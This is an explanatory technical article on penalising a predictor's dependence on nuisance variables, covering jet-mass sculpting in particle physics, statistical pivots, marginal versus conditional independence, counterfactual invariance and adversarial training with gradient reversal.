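# Training predictors to be independent of nuisance variables: adversarial and two-sample penalties

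## Nuisance variables and why a predictor should ignore them

A nuisance variable is a quantity that affects the data but should not affect the prediction. A model's output may depend on which scanner took a medical image, for example, or on the mass of the object in question when the model sorts particle collisions. One family of remedies adds a second penalty to the usual training penalty for wrong predictions. The added penalty grows with the statistical dependence between the model's output and the nuisance variable. Particle physics, where much of the method was developed, provides a clear example of the problem.

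### A classifier that learns the mass

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides protons. A quark or gluon (the constituents of protons) that flies out of a collision reaches the detector as a jet, a narrow spray of particles whose combined energy and momentum give the jet a mass. Heavier particles also produce jets. One of them is the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force and usually decays into a quark and an antiquark. The most recent measurement of its mass cited in *Measurement of the jet mass in hadronic decays of boosted W bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) is 80.36 GeV. A slow W produces two separate jets, while a very fast one produces a single wide jet with a mass near 80 GeV. Ordinary jets have a continuous range of masses and vastly outnumber W jets.

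Physicists call the events they are looking for the signal and the ordinary events that resemble them the background. A classifier for W jets scores each jet using measurements of its internal structure, above all whether its energy falls in two clumps or one. In ordinary training, the classifier also learns to treat a mass near 80 GeV as strong evidence of a W jet. Søgaard's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Dark Matter and How To Find It*, shows the effect in simulated data from the ATLAS experiment. After a cut on the score of a neural network or a boosted decision tree, the surviving background has almost the same mass distribution as real W jets. This false peak is called sculpting. A cut on a single hand-designed structure variable distorts the background's mass distribution only moderately.

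Søgaard notes that this does limited harm when looking for W bosons, because the W mass is known. It does more harm in searches for a new particle of unknown mass, where physicists plot the masses of the selected jets and look for a narrow bump on a smooth slope. They must then estimate how many background jets would fall in the bump's mass range without a new particle. Simulations often model the background too poorly to give that estimate, so physicists fit a smooth curve to the sidebands, the mass ranges on either side of the bump, and interpolate between them.

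Shimmin, Sadowski and colleagues (2017), in *Decorrelated Jet Substructure Tagging using Adversarial Neural Networks*, explain how sculpting undermines this fit. The cut leaves little data in the sidebands to constrain the curve, and the remaining background has the shape of a signal. Sculpting also undermines a common cross-check, in which physicists use the mass spectrum of the jets that the classifier rejects, nearly all of them background, as a template for the accepted ones. If the cut depends on mass, the two spectra no longer match.

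A weaker classifier can therefore make a better search. Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, give the approximate significance of a discovery as

S / √(B + σ²),

where S and B count the signal and background events that pass the cut and σ is the systematic uncertainty on B. Suppose that 100 signal events pass. A sharp classifier that lets through 400 background events, known only to within 40, gives 100/√(400 + 1600), or about 2.2. A blunter one that lets through 900, known to within 10, gives 100/√(900 + 100), or about 3.2.

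The problem persists with stronger networks. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes a tagger trained on simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, so that no single mass would identify the signal. *Classifying hadronic objects in ATLAS with ML/AI algorithms* (Toffolin, 2026) describes a W tagger trained with an adversarial penalty on mass dependence. This tagger rejects less background than the version without the penalty.

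### Attributes, unknown parameters and domains

Jet mass is an observed attribute. The detector gives a value for every jet, and this value varies between jets in the same dataset. Personal characteristics that a decision cannot legally depend on are also nuisances of this kind.

An unknown parameter of the data-generating process is a setting that is the same for a whole data set but not known exactly, such as the factor by which a detector overstates energies. Real data come from one true value of the parameter, so they cannot by themselves show how a predictor's score would change if the value were different. Researchers therefore use a simulator to generate training examples at many plausible values, and they record the value used for each example. At test time the value remains unknown.

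A domain label identifies the source of an example, such as a particular hospital, a simulator or the real detector. It usually takes a handful of unordered values, and a model in use may receive examples from a source that was absent from training.

The same penalty can serve all three, but the reason for wanting independence differs. With an unknown parameter, independence is close to the real aim, because a classifier's error rates then stay the same whatever the parameter's true value. With an attribute, independence is often a proxy for another goal. Shimmin and colleagues point out that jet mass is not strictly a nuisance parameter. Physicists don't know the shape of the background and have no agreed set of parameters for it, and "mass-independence is not in itself the goal". A flat response in mass is useful because it keeps the sidebands trustworthy.

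### Pivots

Statisticians had a word for the desired property long before anyone trained a neural network. A pivot, as UW-Madison's *Stat 610 Lecture 16* (2016) defines it, is a known function of the data and the parameters whose distribution does not depend on any unknown quantity. The classical example is Student's t. Draw n observations from a normal population whose mean μ and spread σ are both unknown, compute their average x̄ and sample standard deviation s, and form

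t = (x̄ − μ)√n / s.

The quantity of interest is μ, and σ is the nuisance. Doubling σ doubles the typical size of both x̄ − μ and s, so the distribution of their ratio doesn't change. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935), R. A. Fisher stressed that the distribution of t depends only on the sample size.

The t statistic is useful because its distribution doesn't depend on σ. *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) retells Fisher's treatment of Darwin's experiment on 15 pairs of cross- and self-fertilised plants. The average difference in height was 20.93 eighths of an inch, and s/√15 was 9.746. With 15 pairs, t falls outside ±2.145 in 5 per cent of samples whatever μ and σ are, so we can calculate a plausible range for μ, 20.93 ± 20.90, without knowing σ.

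Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, carried the idea over to predictors. Write X for the inputs, Y for the label, Z for the nuisance variable and f(X) for the score. The score is a pivot if

p(f(X) = s | Z = z) = p(f(X) = s | Z = z′)

for every score s and every pair of nuisance values z and z′. This is the same as saying that f(X) and Z are statistically independent. There is one difference from the t-statistic. Its formula contains the unknown μ, while a score can use only what the detector or camera recorded. No cancellation comes for free, and training has to find a function that achieves it.

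Independence prevents sculpting because the cut then keeps the same fraction of background jets at every mass. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the mass histogram of the surviving jets has the same shape as the original and a tenth of the height. Independence only needs to hold among background jets for this to work. It is also a stronger condition than a search strictly needs. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) observe in *DisCo Fever* that independence guarantees a smooth background, but that a background can be smooth without it.

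### Why deleting the variable is not enough

Withholding Z from the model does not guarantee that its predictions will be independent of Z. Bradshaw and colleagues trained classifiers to find jets from a 200 GeV particle using eleven variables that describe how a jet's energy spreads around one, two, three or four axes. They left out both the jet's mass and its momentum transverse to the beam. The neural network separated signal from background well, with an area under the curve of 0.872 (the chance that a random signal jet outscores a random background jet), against 0.747 for the best-known single variable. But the background that survived a tight cut still peaked at the mass of the signal. One of the eleven inputs tracks the ratio of mass to transverse momentum, which is nearly equivalent to the mass among jets of similar momentum. Kasieczka and Shih explain more generally that many inputs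 correlate with mass and a flexible model can exploit the correlations.

When Z is an unknown parameter, it can't be deleted from the inputs because it isn't one of them. Louppe and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. Class 0 scatters around (0, 0) and class 1 around (1, 1 + z), where z is an unknown shift drawn from a standard normal distribution. The classifier never receives z, yet the distribution of its scores changes markedly between z = −1, z = 0 and z = 1, because a large upward shift moves class 1 away from class 0 and makes its points easier to recognise. The score distribution also changes with z when the classifier is trained only at z = 0.

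Deleting the nuisance variable from the inputs can even make a predictor depend on it more. Suppose the inputs are a = Y + Z and b = Z, where Y is the target and Z is a nuisance variable independent of Y. A model given both inputs can compute a − b, which is exactly Y, but a model given only a has an input that varies with Z. A network may need the nuisance variable to subtract its effect, so Shimmin and colleagues kept jet mass among their classifier's eleven inputs and constrained the classifier's output instead.

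### The penalised objective

Borisyak (2019), in *Learning to pivot*, a set of lecture slides, puts the approach in its general form: a prediction loss plus a measure of dependence. With a weight λ to set the balance, training minimises

L(f) = L_pred(f) + λ · D(f(X), Z).

L_pred is the ordinary loss, such as a classifier's cross-entropy, and D measures how strongly the score depends on the nuisance variable. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As λ grows, training increasingly favors independence over accuracy wherever the two conflict. Minimizing D alone would not work, because a predictor that returns the same number for every input is independent of Z but useless.

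Choosing D is most of the technical work. Kasieczka and Shih want it to be computable from a finite sample, differentiable so that gradient descent can use it, and zero only under independence. The correlation coefficient doesn't meet the last requirement. If Z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the score equals Z², their correlation is zero, but they are dependent because a score of 0 implies that Z is 0.

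Mutual information passes that test, and it rests on entropy. The entropy of a discrete variable,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

is the average uncertainty about its value in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for a foregone conclusion. The conditional entropy H(Z | f(X)) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the score is known. Their difference is the mutual information,

I(f(X); Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | f(X)),

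which is never negative and is zero only when the score and Z are independent.

In a made-up example, two classifiers each sort the same 100 background jets, 50 near the W mass and 50 elsewhere, into high and low scores.

| Score | Ordinary training: near W mass | Ordinary training: elsewhere | With penalty: near W mass | With penalty: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
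| Low | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Without the score, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a background jet's mass is near the W mass. After ordinary training, a background jet with a high score has an 80 per cent chance of being near the W mass, so four-fifths of the selected background is W-like. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, and it is the same for a low score. The mutual information between score and mass is therefore 0.28 bits. With the penalty, half the background jets are near the W mass at either score, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Selecting on the score then leaves the background's composition unchanged.

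For a continuous Z, an integral replaces the sum. The resulting differential entropy is 1.419 in natural-log units for a standard normal variable and can be negative for other distributions, but mutual information keeps its meaning. Kasieczka and Shih note that mutual information is hard to compute directly from a sample without binning the values. Some methods therefore train a second model, an adversary, to predict Z from the score and use its success as the measure, while others replace mutual information with a distance or correlation that can be calculated directly from a sample.

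### Score or representation

A neural network computes its score from a representation, the list of values in one of its inner layers, and the penalty can apply to either. If the representation is independent of Z, so is everything computed from it, including the score. But the score can be independent of Z even when the representation is not. In the example with a = Y + Z and b = Z, a layer that holds both a and b contains Z, but the score a − b is just Y. A penalty on that layer would prevent this harmless calculation.

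Louppe and colleagues show that constraining the one-dimensional score is enough to make a predictor pivotal. One could constrain an inner layer in the same way, but they say this "is not necessary". Measuring dependence on the nuisance variable also takes far less data for a single score than for a layer with hundreds of units. Constraining the layer is worth the extra difficulty when other models will reuse it for new tasks, because a second predictor could extract nuisance information from it even if the first predictor's score is independent of the nuisance variable.

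### Origins

The statistical strand goes back to the agricultural station at Rothamsted in the 1920s. By Zabell's account, the biologist E. J. Maskell remarked there that the percentiles of t would give interval estimates at any confidence level. In 1930 Fisher published a general method for building a pivot from a continuous statistic whose distribution depends on one parameter.

Machine learning researchers sought the same property for other reasons. Fairness researchers wanted decisions that did not depend on attributes such as gender or age, and in 2012 Kamishima and colleagues added a "prejudice remover" to a classifier's loss that estimated the distribution of the score for each value of the attribute. Researchers in domain adaptation, which moves a model from one source of data to another, wanted representations that looked alike in both. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced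 generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot tell from real data, and both fields adopted the idea of training one network against another. Ganin and Lempitsky used an adversary to hide the domain in 2014, and Edwards and Storkey used one to hide a protected attribute in 2015.

Nearly all of this work treated Z as binary and reduced some distance between two distributions, an approach that does not extend to a continuous quantity such as an energy scale. Kamishima's penalty could in principle handle more values, but it needed enough examples at each one to estimate a separate distribution. Louppe and colleagues instead had the adversary output a probability density for Z given the score, for example a mixture of five Gaussians, so one network could cover a continuous range of nuisance values without a separate sample for each. Shimmin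 and colleagues applied the method to jet mass in 2017, dividing the mass range into ten bins for the adversary to predict.

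## Independence overall or independence within each class

The equation that defines a pivot pools all examples regardless of label. Louppe and colleagues also state a version that compares only examples with the same label. The two versions rule out different predictors, and a penalty that enforces the wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy or even make a model more sensitive to the nuisance variable.

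### Marginal, conditional and background-only independence

Marginal independence, written f(X) ⟂ Z, is the pivot condition itself. Conditional independence, written f(X) ⟂ Z | Y, applies that condition separately to each label. Write F(s | z, y) for the probability that an example with nuisance value z and label y scores at most s. Conditional independence requires

F(s | z, y) = F(s | z′, y)

for every threshold s, every pair of nuisance values z and z′, and every label y. Suppose a classifier scores chest X-rays from two scanners for signs of pneumonia. It satisfies the marginal condition if the scores have the same distribution on both scanners. It satisfies the conditional one if that is true among the patients who have pneumonia and, separately, among those who don't. Fairness researchers call the marginal condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds.

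Particle physicists often impose the conditional equation only for background events (Y = 0). The only change this requires in the adversarial method is to train the adversary on the scores of background events alone. They do this because a search tests the hypothesis that the data contain no signal. Under that hypothesis, every event is background, so the scores of signal events don't affect the false alarm rate.

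If a search has 1,000 background events and a cut on the score keeps 10 per cent of them at every value of Z, about 100 should pass, give or take 10, so 130 would be an excess of three standard deviations. If the cut instead kept 10 per cent at one value of Z and 13 per cent at another, 130 events could include signal or be background alone. A dependence on Z among signal events does less harm, because it changes the chance of detecting a real particle but not the chance of a false discovery. Louppe and colleagues required independence only among background events for W jets. Their nuisance variable was pileup, the extra proton collisions that overlap with the one of interest, which averaged 50 in one of the two conditions and was absent in the other.

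Marginal and conditional independence are compatible only in special cases. If conditional independence holds, then

P(f(X) = s | Z = z) = Σ P(f(X) = s | Y = y) · P(Y = y | Z = z),

where the sum runs over the labels y. With two labels, the difference between the score distributions at z and z′ is therefore

[P(f(X) = s | Y = 1) − P(f(X) = s | Y = 0)] · [P(Y = 1 | Z = z) − P(Y = 1 | Z = z′)].

This is zero for every s only if the label is equally common at both values of Z, or if the score has the same distribution for both labels and so carries no information about the label. When the label's frequency varies with Z, a useful predictor therefore cannot be independent of Z both overall and within each class.

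The same sum shows one advantage of conditional independence. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for models whose training labels are tied to the source of the data, uses it to show that the overall distribution of predictions then depends only on how the model treats each label and how common each label is, not on the link between Y and Z. The link between label and source can therefore change without changing the model's error rates, as long as the overall mix of labels stays the same.

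### What marginal independence costs

Suppose two groups are the same size, and label 1 has a frequency of 0.3 in group Z = 0 and 0.7 in group Z = 1. A perfect predictor satisfies conditional independence because its output is constant within each label. It violates marginal independence because it outputs 1 for 30 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second.

Now require marginal independence. Write Ŷ for the predicted label, q for the share of each group that the predictor labels 1 (the same share in both groups), and b for the true share in a given group. A wrong prediction is one where |Ŷ − Y| = 1, so the group's error rate is the average of |Ŷ − Y|. An average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average:

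error ≥ |q − b|.

If a predictor labels 50 of 100 people 1 and only 30 of them are, at least 20 of its predictions are wrong. Adding the two groups gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |q − 0.3| + |0.7 − q| ≥ 0.4,

since the distances from any point to 0.3 and 0.7 can't sum to less than the gap between them. The average error over the two groups is at least 20 per cent. The table gives the fewest errors possible for several values of q.

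| Share labelled 1 in each group | Errors per 100, group 0 | Errors per 100, group 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 70% | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 50% |

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under marginal independence, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their label frequencies. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. The result holds for every algorithm, and a related bound limits domain adaptation, where Z is the source of the data. Relaxing the independence requirement lowers the bound only gradually. If the predictor's positive rates may differ by 0.1 between the groups, the same steps give a sum of at least 0.3.

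The bound weighs the groups equally, so a predictor subject to it can still have a low overall error if one group is small. If group 1 made up a tenth of the data, a predictor with q = 0.3 could be right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about 40 per cent of group 1, for an overall error of 4 per cent.

These errors are measured against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a predictor of reoffending in a place where race affects which crimes the police report and prosecute but not who commits them. The groups' recorded rates then differ because of reporting and prosecution, and some of the "errors" that marginal independence forces are correct predictions of who reoffends. So the right condition depends on why Y and Z are associated in the data.

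### Counterfactual invariance

Engineers often test language models by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. If "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food", the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review should stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of stress test into a definition. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

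f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all z and z′, except perhaps on a set of examples with probability zero.

The definition compares two versions of the same example, but we observe only one, so ordinary data can't directly confirm that a predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues found that an invariant predictor must satisfy one of the two independences. They start from the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, written here as X⊥ without their subscript Z. In a film review where Z is the genre, X⊥ might include the warmth of the prose but not the actors' names. An invariant predictor can use only X⊥, so its score is independent of Z whenever X⊥ is. Whether X⊥ is independent of Z depends on the direction of cause and effect between features and label, and on the source of the association between Y and Z. The association may come from confounding, where a third factor influences both, or from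 selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both. Their Theorem 3.2 has three cases.

**The label causes the features.** A critic's opinion of a film (Y, the star rating) and the film's genre (Z) both affect the text of the review. Suppose that fans of romantic comedies rate every film generously. Warm prose then predicts a high rating, which in turn predicts a romantic comedy, so X⊥ carries information about genre, but only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, warm prose gives no further information about genre, so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⟂ Z | Y. This holds under both confounding and selection.

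**The features cause the label, with confounding.** Suppose Y is whether readers vote a product review helpful, and Z is whether the review is positive. Books may attract both positive reviews and readers who vote generously. Let X⊥ be the clarity of the writing. Clarity affects the votes but is unrelated to the type of product, so it is independent of sentiment, and an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⟂ Z. Conditioning on the label would do harm because it links clarity to sentiment, and the two are independent in the full data. Among reviews with many helpful votes, a badly written one is more likely to be about a book, and therefore more likely to be positive.

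**The features cause the label, with selection.** Suppose a website deletes negative reviews that few readers found helpful. The remaining negative reviews have many helpful votes, so they tend to be well written, and clarity becomes associated with negative sentiment (Z). This association disappears among reviews with the same number of votes (Y), so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⟂ Z | Y. This result also requires that there be no confounding and that the association be "purely spurious", which means that once we know X⊥ and Z, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y. The second assumption would fail if cheerful reviewers wrote longer reviews and length earned votes, because clarity and sentiment would then be associated among reviews with equal votes.

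All three cases assume that nothing else links X⊥ to Z. Veitch and colleagues note that if a common cause links them, the penalty discards more information than necessary.

They also show that the most accurate invariant predictor in the training domain is also the most accurate invariant predictor in a new domain when the spurious link between Y and Z changes but the causal relations and the frequency of each label stay the same. If the features cause the label, this result again requires a purely spurious association, and in the confounded case the confounder's influence on Y must also be additive.

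An invariant predictor can also have to ignore information that is useful in every domain. Suppose Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the only feature is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A feature value of 1 then means that Y = 1, whatever the domain, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the feature because a change in Z could change it.

### Tests on product reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to predict a label from text. They added λ times a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, with λ between 0 and 128. Both penalties used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that one can estimate from samples. The marginal penalty is the MMD between the scores at Z = 0 and at Z = 1, and the conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs computed within each label.

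In the first experiment they added an artificial nuisance to 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with Y = 1 for four or five stars. A coin flip set Z for each review, and Z determined which of two meaningless suffixes was added to the words "and" and "the", so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews until Y equalled Z in 30 per cent of them, which left 13,315 for training. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual for each review. The stars determine the text here, so the conditional penalty is the right one according to the theory. With it, the share of reviews whose predicted label changed after a swap fell to 1.4 per cent. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent, and strong marginal penalties severely reduced accuracy.

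The two-group example explains that loss. In this training set the label's frequency is 0.3 in one suffix group and 0.7 in the other, so a classifier that fully satisfied the marginal condition would misclassify at least 20 per cent of reviews, while the conditional penalty imposes no such minimum error.

In the second experiment, Z was the sentiment of real reviews, negative for one or two stars and positive for four or five. For a features-cause-label task, Y was whether a review's helpful votes exceeded a threshold. Veitch and colleagues set the threshold separately for each sentiment to give Y and Z the association they wanted, and trained on 58,393 reviews. For a label-causes-features task, Y was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and they selected a subset of reviews with the same association, using 157,616 for training. They stress-tested the models by swapping positive and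 negative adjectives.

In both tasks, the penalty the theory recommends made predicted probabilities change less after a swap. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty, which the theory advises against, made the model more sensitive to swaps than a model trained without a penalty. The experiments also used test sets in which the association between sentiment and label was weaker or reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance once sentiment and label agreed in 80 per cent of reviews. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy under such shifts but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. The swaps are a much rougher test than the planted suffix, because exchanging a review's adjectives does not produce what an unhappy customer would have written.

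The third test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. People wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. They used words such as "not" far more often in contradictions, and a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears. Veitch and colleagues defined Z as whether such a word appears, divided the pairs into six groups by label and Z, and measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly raised this accuracy, while overall accuracy fell only a little. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same answer, which is independent of Z but has zero accuracy in the worst group.

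### Independence without invariance

The theorem establishes only that invariance implies independence. A penalty enforces the right independence condition in the hope that the predictor will also be invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that it need not be, because independence is a property of distributions, while invariance must hold for each example.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed how wide the gap is with an example that has only two binary variables, Z and a score that Z affects. Each example must respond to Z in one of four ways, and the table gives the share of each response in two imaginary worlds.

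| Response to Z | Score if Z = 0 | Score if Z = 1 | Share in world A | Share in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always high | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Follows Z | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Reverses Z | 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

In both worlds, half the examples score 1 when Z = 0 and half score 1 when Z = 1, so the score is independent of Z and no amount of ordinary data can distinguish the worlds. Changing Z would alter no scores in world A and every score in world B, and mixtures of the two produce every proportion in between. Adding variables unrelated to Z and the score creates more independences but doesn't restrict the mixture. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences bounds how often a binary prediction would change if Z changed, so a small penalty value doesn't show that violations are rare.

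The result uses only independences, which do not bound how many decisions could change with Z. The frequency of high scores can provide such a bound. If Z is unconfounded and only 10 per cent of examples score 1 at each value of Z, then at most 10 per cent can follow Z and at most 10 per cent can reverse it, so at most a fifth of the decisions could change. This bound follows from Fawkes and Evans's formula for the two-variable model and is most useful for predictors that select a small fraction of examples.

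World B would also do no harm in a particle search. The number of background events that pass the cut is the same at every Z, which is enough for testing the no-signal hypothesis. But World B would matter to a loan applicant, whose outcome would have been different with a different value of Z.

Fawkes and Evans also argue that invariance is rare even among models with the right independences. They describe each discrete causal model by a list of probabilities, like the four shares in the table. Exact invariance is a polynomial equation in these numbers, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. A model drawn at random from those that satisfy the independences would therefore almost never be invariant. By similar reasoning, in almost all discrete models an invariant predictor can use only inputs that Z doesn't affect, so if Z affects every input, the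 predictor must be constant.

This argument is weaker than the example in the table. Any exact equality, including the independences themselves, has zero volume, and real data-generating processes aren't random draws. In the planted-suffix experiment, a classifier that ignored the suffixes would be perfectly invariant, even though Z affects the words it uses.

### Assumptions that close the gap

Anthis and Veitch reach the opposite conclusion by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel. World B breaks this assumption because the examples that follow Z exactly offset those that reverse it. Under faithfulness, they show that invariance is equivalent to an independence condition, and the causal structure determines which one. In their policing example, where Z distorts the recorded label,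 the condition is marginal independence. If selection into the data depends on the label and Z, it is conditional independence. If selection depends on the features and Z, it is calibration, Y ⟂ Z | f(X), which requires examples with the same score to have the same mix of labels at every Z.

They checked this on census income data with a simulated protected attribute, building one dataset for each structure and a predictor designed to be invariant. The predictor missed the matching condition by 0.0005, 0.0021 and 0.0040 in the three datasets, and the other conditions by between 0.08 and 0.82. This confirms that invariant predictors have the independence the theory assigns to them, but it doesn't test whether training a predictor to have that independence makes it invariant.

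The dispute is over whether cancellation is plausible. Faithfulness is a reasonable default for a causal process in nature, since exact cancellation would require a coincidence. But gradient descent adjusts a predictor's score until the penalty is small, and a score that rises with Z on some examples and falls with it on others lowers the penalty just as well as a score that ignores Z. Training can therefore produce the cancellation that faithfulness rules out. In the review experiments, the stress tests, not the penalty values, showed that this largely hadn't happened.

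Fairness researchers have had a similar debate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defined counterfactual fairness as counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that any predictor with marginal independence is counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. Its proof uses a causal model in which the hidden variable behind each person's data is the prediction itself, so changing the attribute leaves the prediction unchanged by construction. Silva replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) with examples of predictors that have marginal independence but aren't counterfactually fair. Silva's argument is stronger, because counterfactual fairness depends on the true causal model, and a proof that relies on a convenient model can't show that a predictor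 is fair under the true one.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, require less than invariance of each example. Among examples that share certain observed values, only the distribution of predictions would have to be the same under any value of Z. They prove that a conditional independence in observational data guarantees this if the causal graph is known and the hidden noise can be recovered from the observed features. They call the second assumption strong and untestable, and say any method with such a guarantee needs something comparable. The condition can also be stricter than independence from Z alone. For small images of simple shapes, invariance to a shape's horizontal position required predictions to be independent of scale, colour and orientation as well, given the shape and its vertical position. In simulations where the counterfactuals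 were known, predictions varied less with Z as the measured dependence fell.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly accepted the gap and tried to measure or narrow it. *DISCO* (2025) proves that, in its assumed causal model, conditional independence makes the counterfactual indirect and spurious effects on a prediction zero. Those effects are differences between probabilities, so they can be zero even when individual predictions change, if the changes cancel out across examples. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) points out that even a randomised experiment generally can't identify a counterfactual value, because nobody observes the same case in both the factual and counterfactual worlds. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the data to compute bounds on counterfactual quantities instead of single values.

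Rank preservation is one assumption that would close the gap. Under it, an example at the 70th percentile of scores when Z = 0 would also be at the 70th percentile if Z were 1. If Z is unconfounded and the score is independent of it, the 70th percentile is the same number for both values of Z, so the example's score wouldn't change. World B violates the assumption because its high scorers and low scorers trade places. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows that assumptions of this kind can sometimes be tested with data. The test requires covariates that influence the outcome only through its hidden cause. For monotone maps, which preserve rank when the outcome is a single number, the assumption is then consistent with the data exactly when a particular conditional independence holds. The paper illustrates the test on simulated data and on ACTG 175, a clinical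 trial of HIV treatments.

The more direct remedy is to generate counterfactuals and measure invariance after training instead of encouraging it during training, as *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) does for image models. *UNMASK* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence for text classifiers. For each suspicious cue, such as a word that goes with positive reviews, it takes the training examples that contain the cue but have a different label. The cue goes on to a second stage, which uses generated counterfactuals, only if the model predicts the cue's usual label significantly more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, by a one-sided test. This screen avoids generating text for every cue, but it compares average rates, so it would miss a cue that raises the score on some texts and lowers it equally on others.

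## Training against an adversary

Either kind of independence needs a penalty that can be computed during training. Louppe and colleagues estimate mutual information with an adversary, which receives the predictor's score and outputs a probability for each value of the nuisance variable Z. If the score carries no information about Z, the adversary can do no better than predicting the overall frequencies of those values. Training therefore adjusts the predictor to stay accurate while making the adversary's predictions worse.

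### Two losses and alternating updates

Call the predictor f and the adversary r. The predictor's loss L_f is the usual cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples. The adversary receives only the score s = f(x) and outputs r(z | s), an estimate of the probability that Z = z. Its loss L_r is the average of −log r(z | s). Both models share one value function,

E(f, r) = L_f − λL_r.

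The adversary's updates increase E, which simply means lowering L_r. The predictor's updates decrease E, which means lowering L_f and raising L_r.

Each round of training starts with the predictor held fixed. The algorithm draws a minibatch (a small random sample of examples), computes their scores and takes a gradient step that lowers the adversary's loss. It does this K times. Then it holds the adversary fixed, draws a new minibatch and takes one step on the predictor that lowers the sum of

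−log p(y | x) + λ log r(z | s).

In the earlier example of 100 background jets, 80 per cent of the high-scoring jets were near the W mass. An adversary trained on those scores gives "near the W mass" a probability of 0.8 when the score is high and 0.2 when it is low. The predictor can reduce log r(z | s) by moving the score from high to low for a jet near the W mass, and from low to high for a jet elsewhere. If the adversary never changed, the predictor would continue these moves past the point of balance until most jets near the W mass had low scores, and the scores would be just as informative about mass as before. The adversary's K updates in each round adjust its estimates as the predictor changes.

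When Z takes only a few values, the adversary is an ordinary classifier with one output per value. For a continuous Z, it is a mixture density network, which maps each score to the means, standard deviations and weights of the five Gaussians mentioned earlier, 15 numbers in all. An exponential function keeps the standard deviations positive, and a softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The loss is minus the log of the predicted density at the true z. If Z is standard normal and the score is uninformative, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of Z, 1.419. A score that narrowed Z down to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower this minimum to 1.419 + ln 0.5, or 0.73.

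### Gradient reversal

The alternating scheme needs K adversary steps for every predictor step. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had already updated both models in a single pass. Their adversary predicts an example's domain from an inner layer of the network, and they insert a gradient reversal layer between that layer and the adversary. The reversal layer copies its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass.

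The adversary sits after the reversal layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient of its own loss and improves. The layers before the reversal layer receive that gradient multiplied by −λ. If the adversary's loss would rise by 0.3 per unit increase in some inner value, and λ is 2, the earlier layers receive −0.6 instead of 0.3, so gradient descent increases that value and raises the adversary's loss. Without the sign flip, training would make the domains easier to tell apart.

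No mathematical function behaves this way. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the layer as a "pseudo-function" R that satisfies two incompatible equations, R(x) = x and dR/dx = −I (for λ = 1). Automatic differentiation software can still implement it in a few lines because programmers can specify the forward and backward computations separately.

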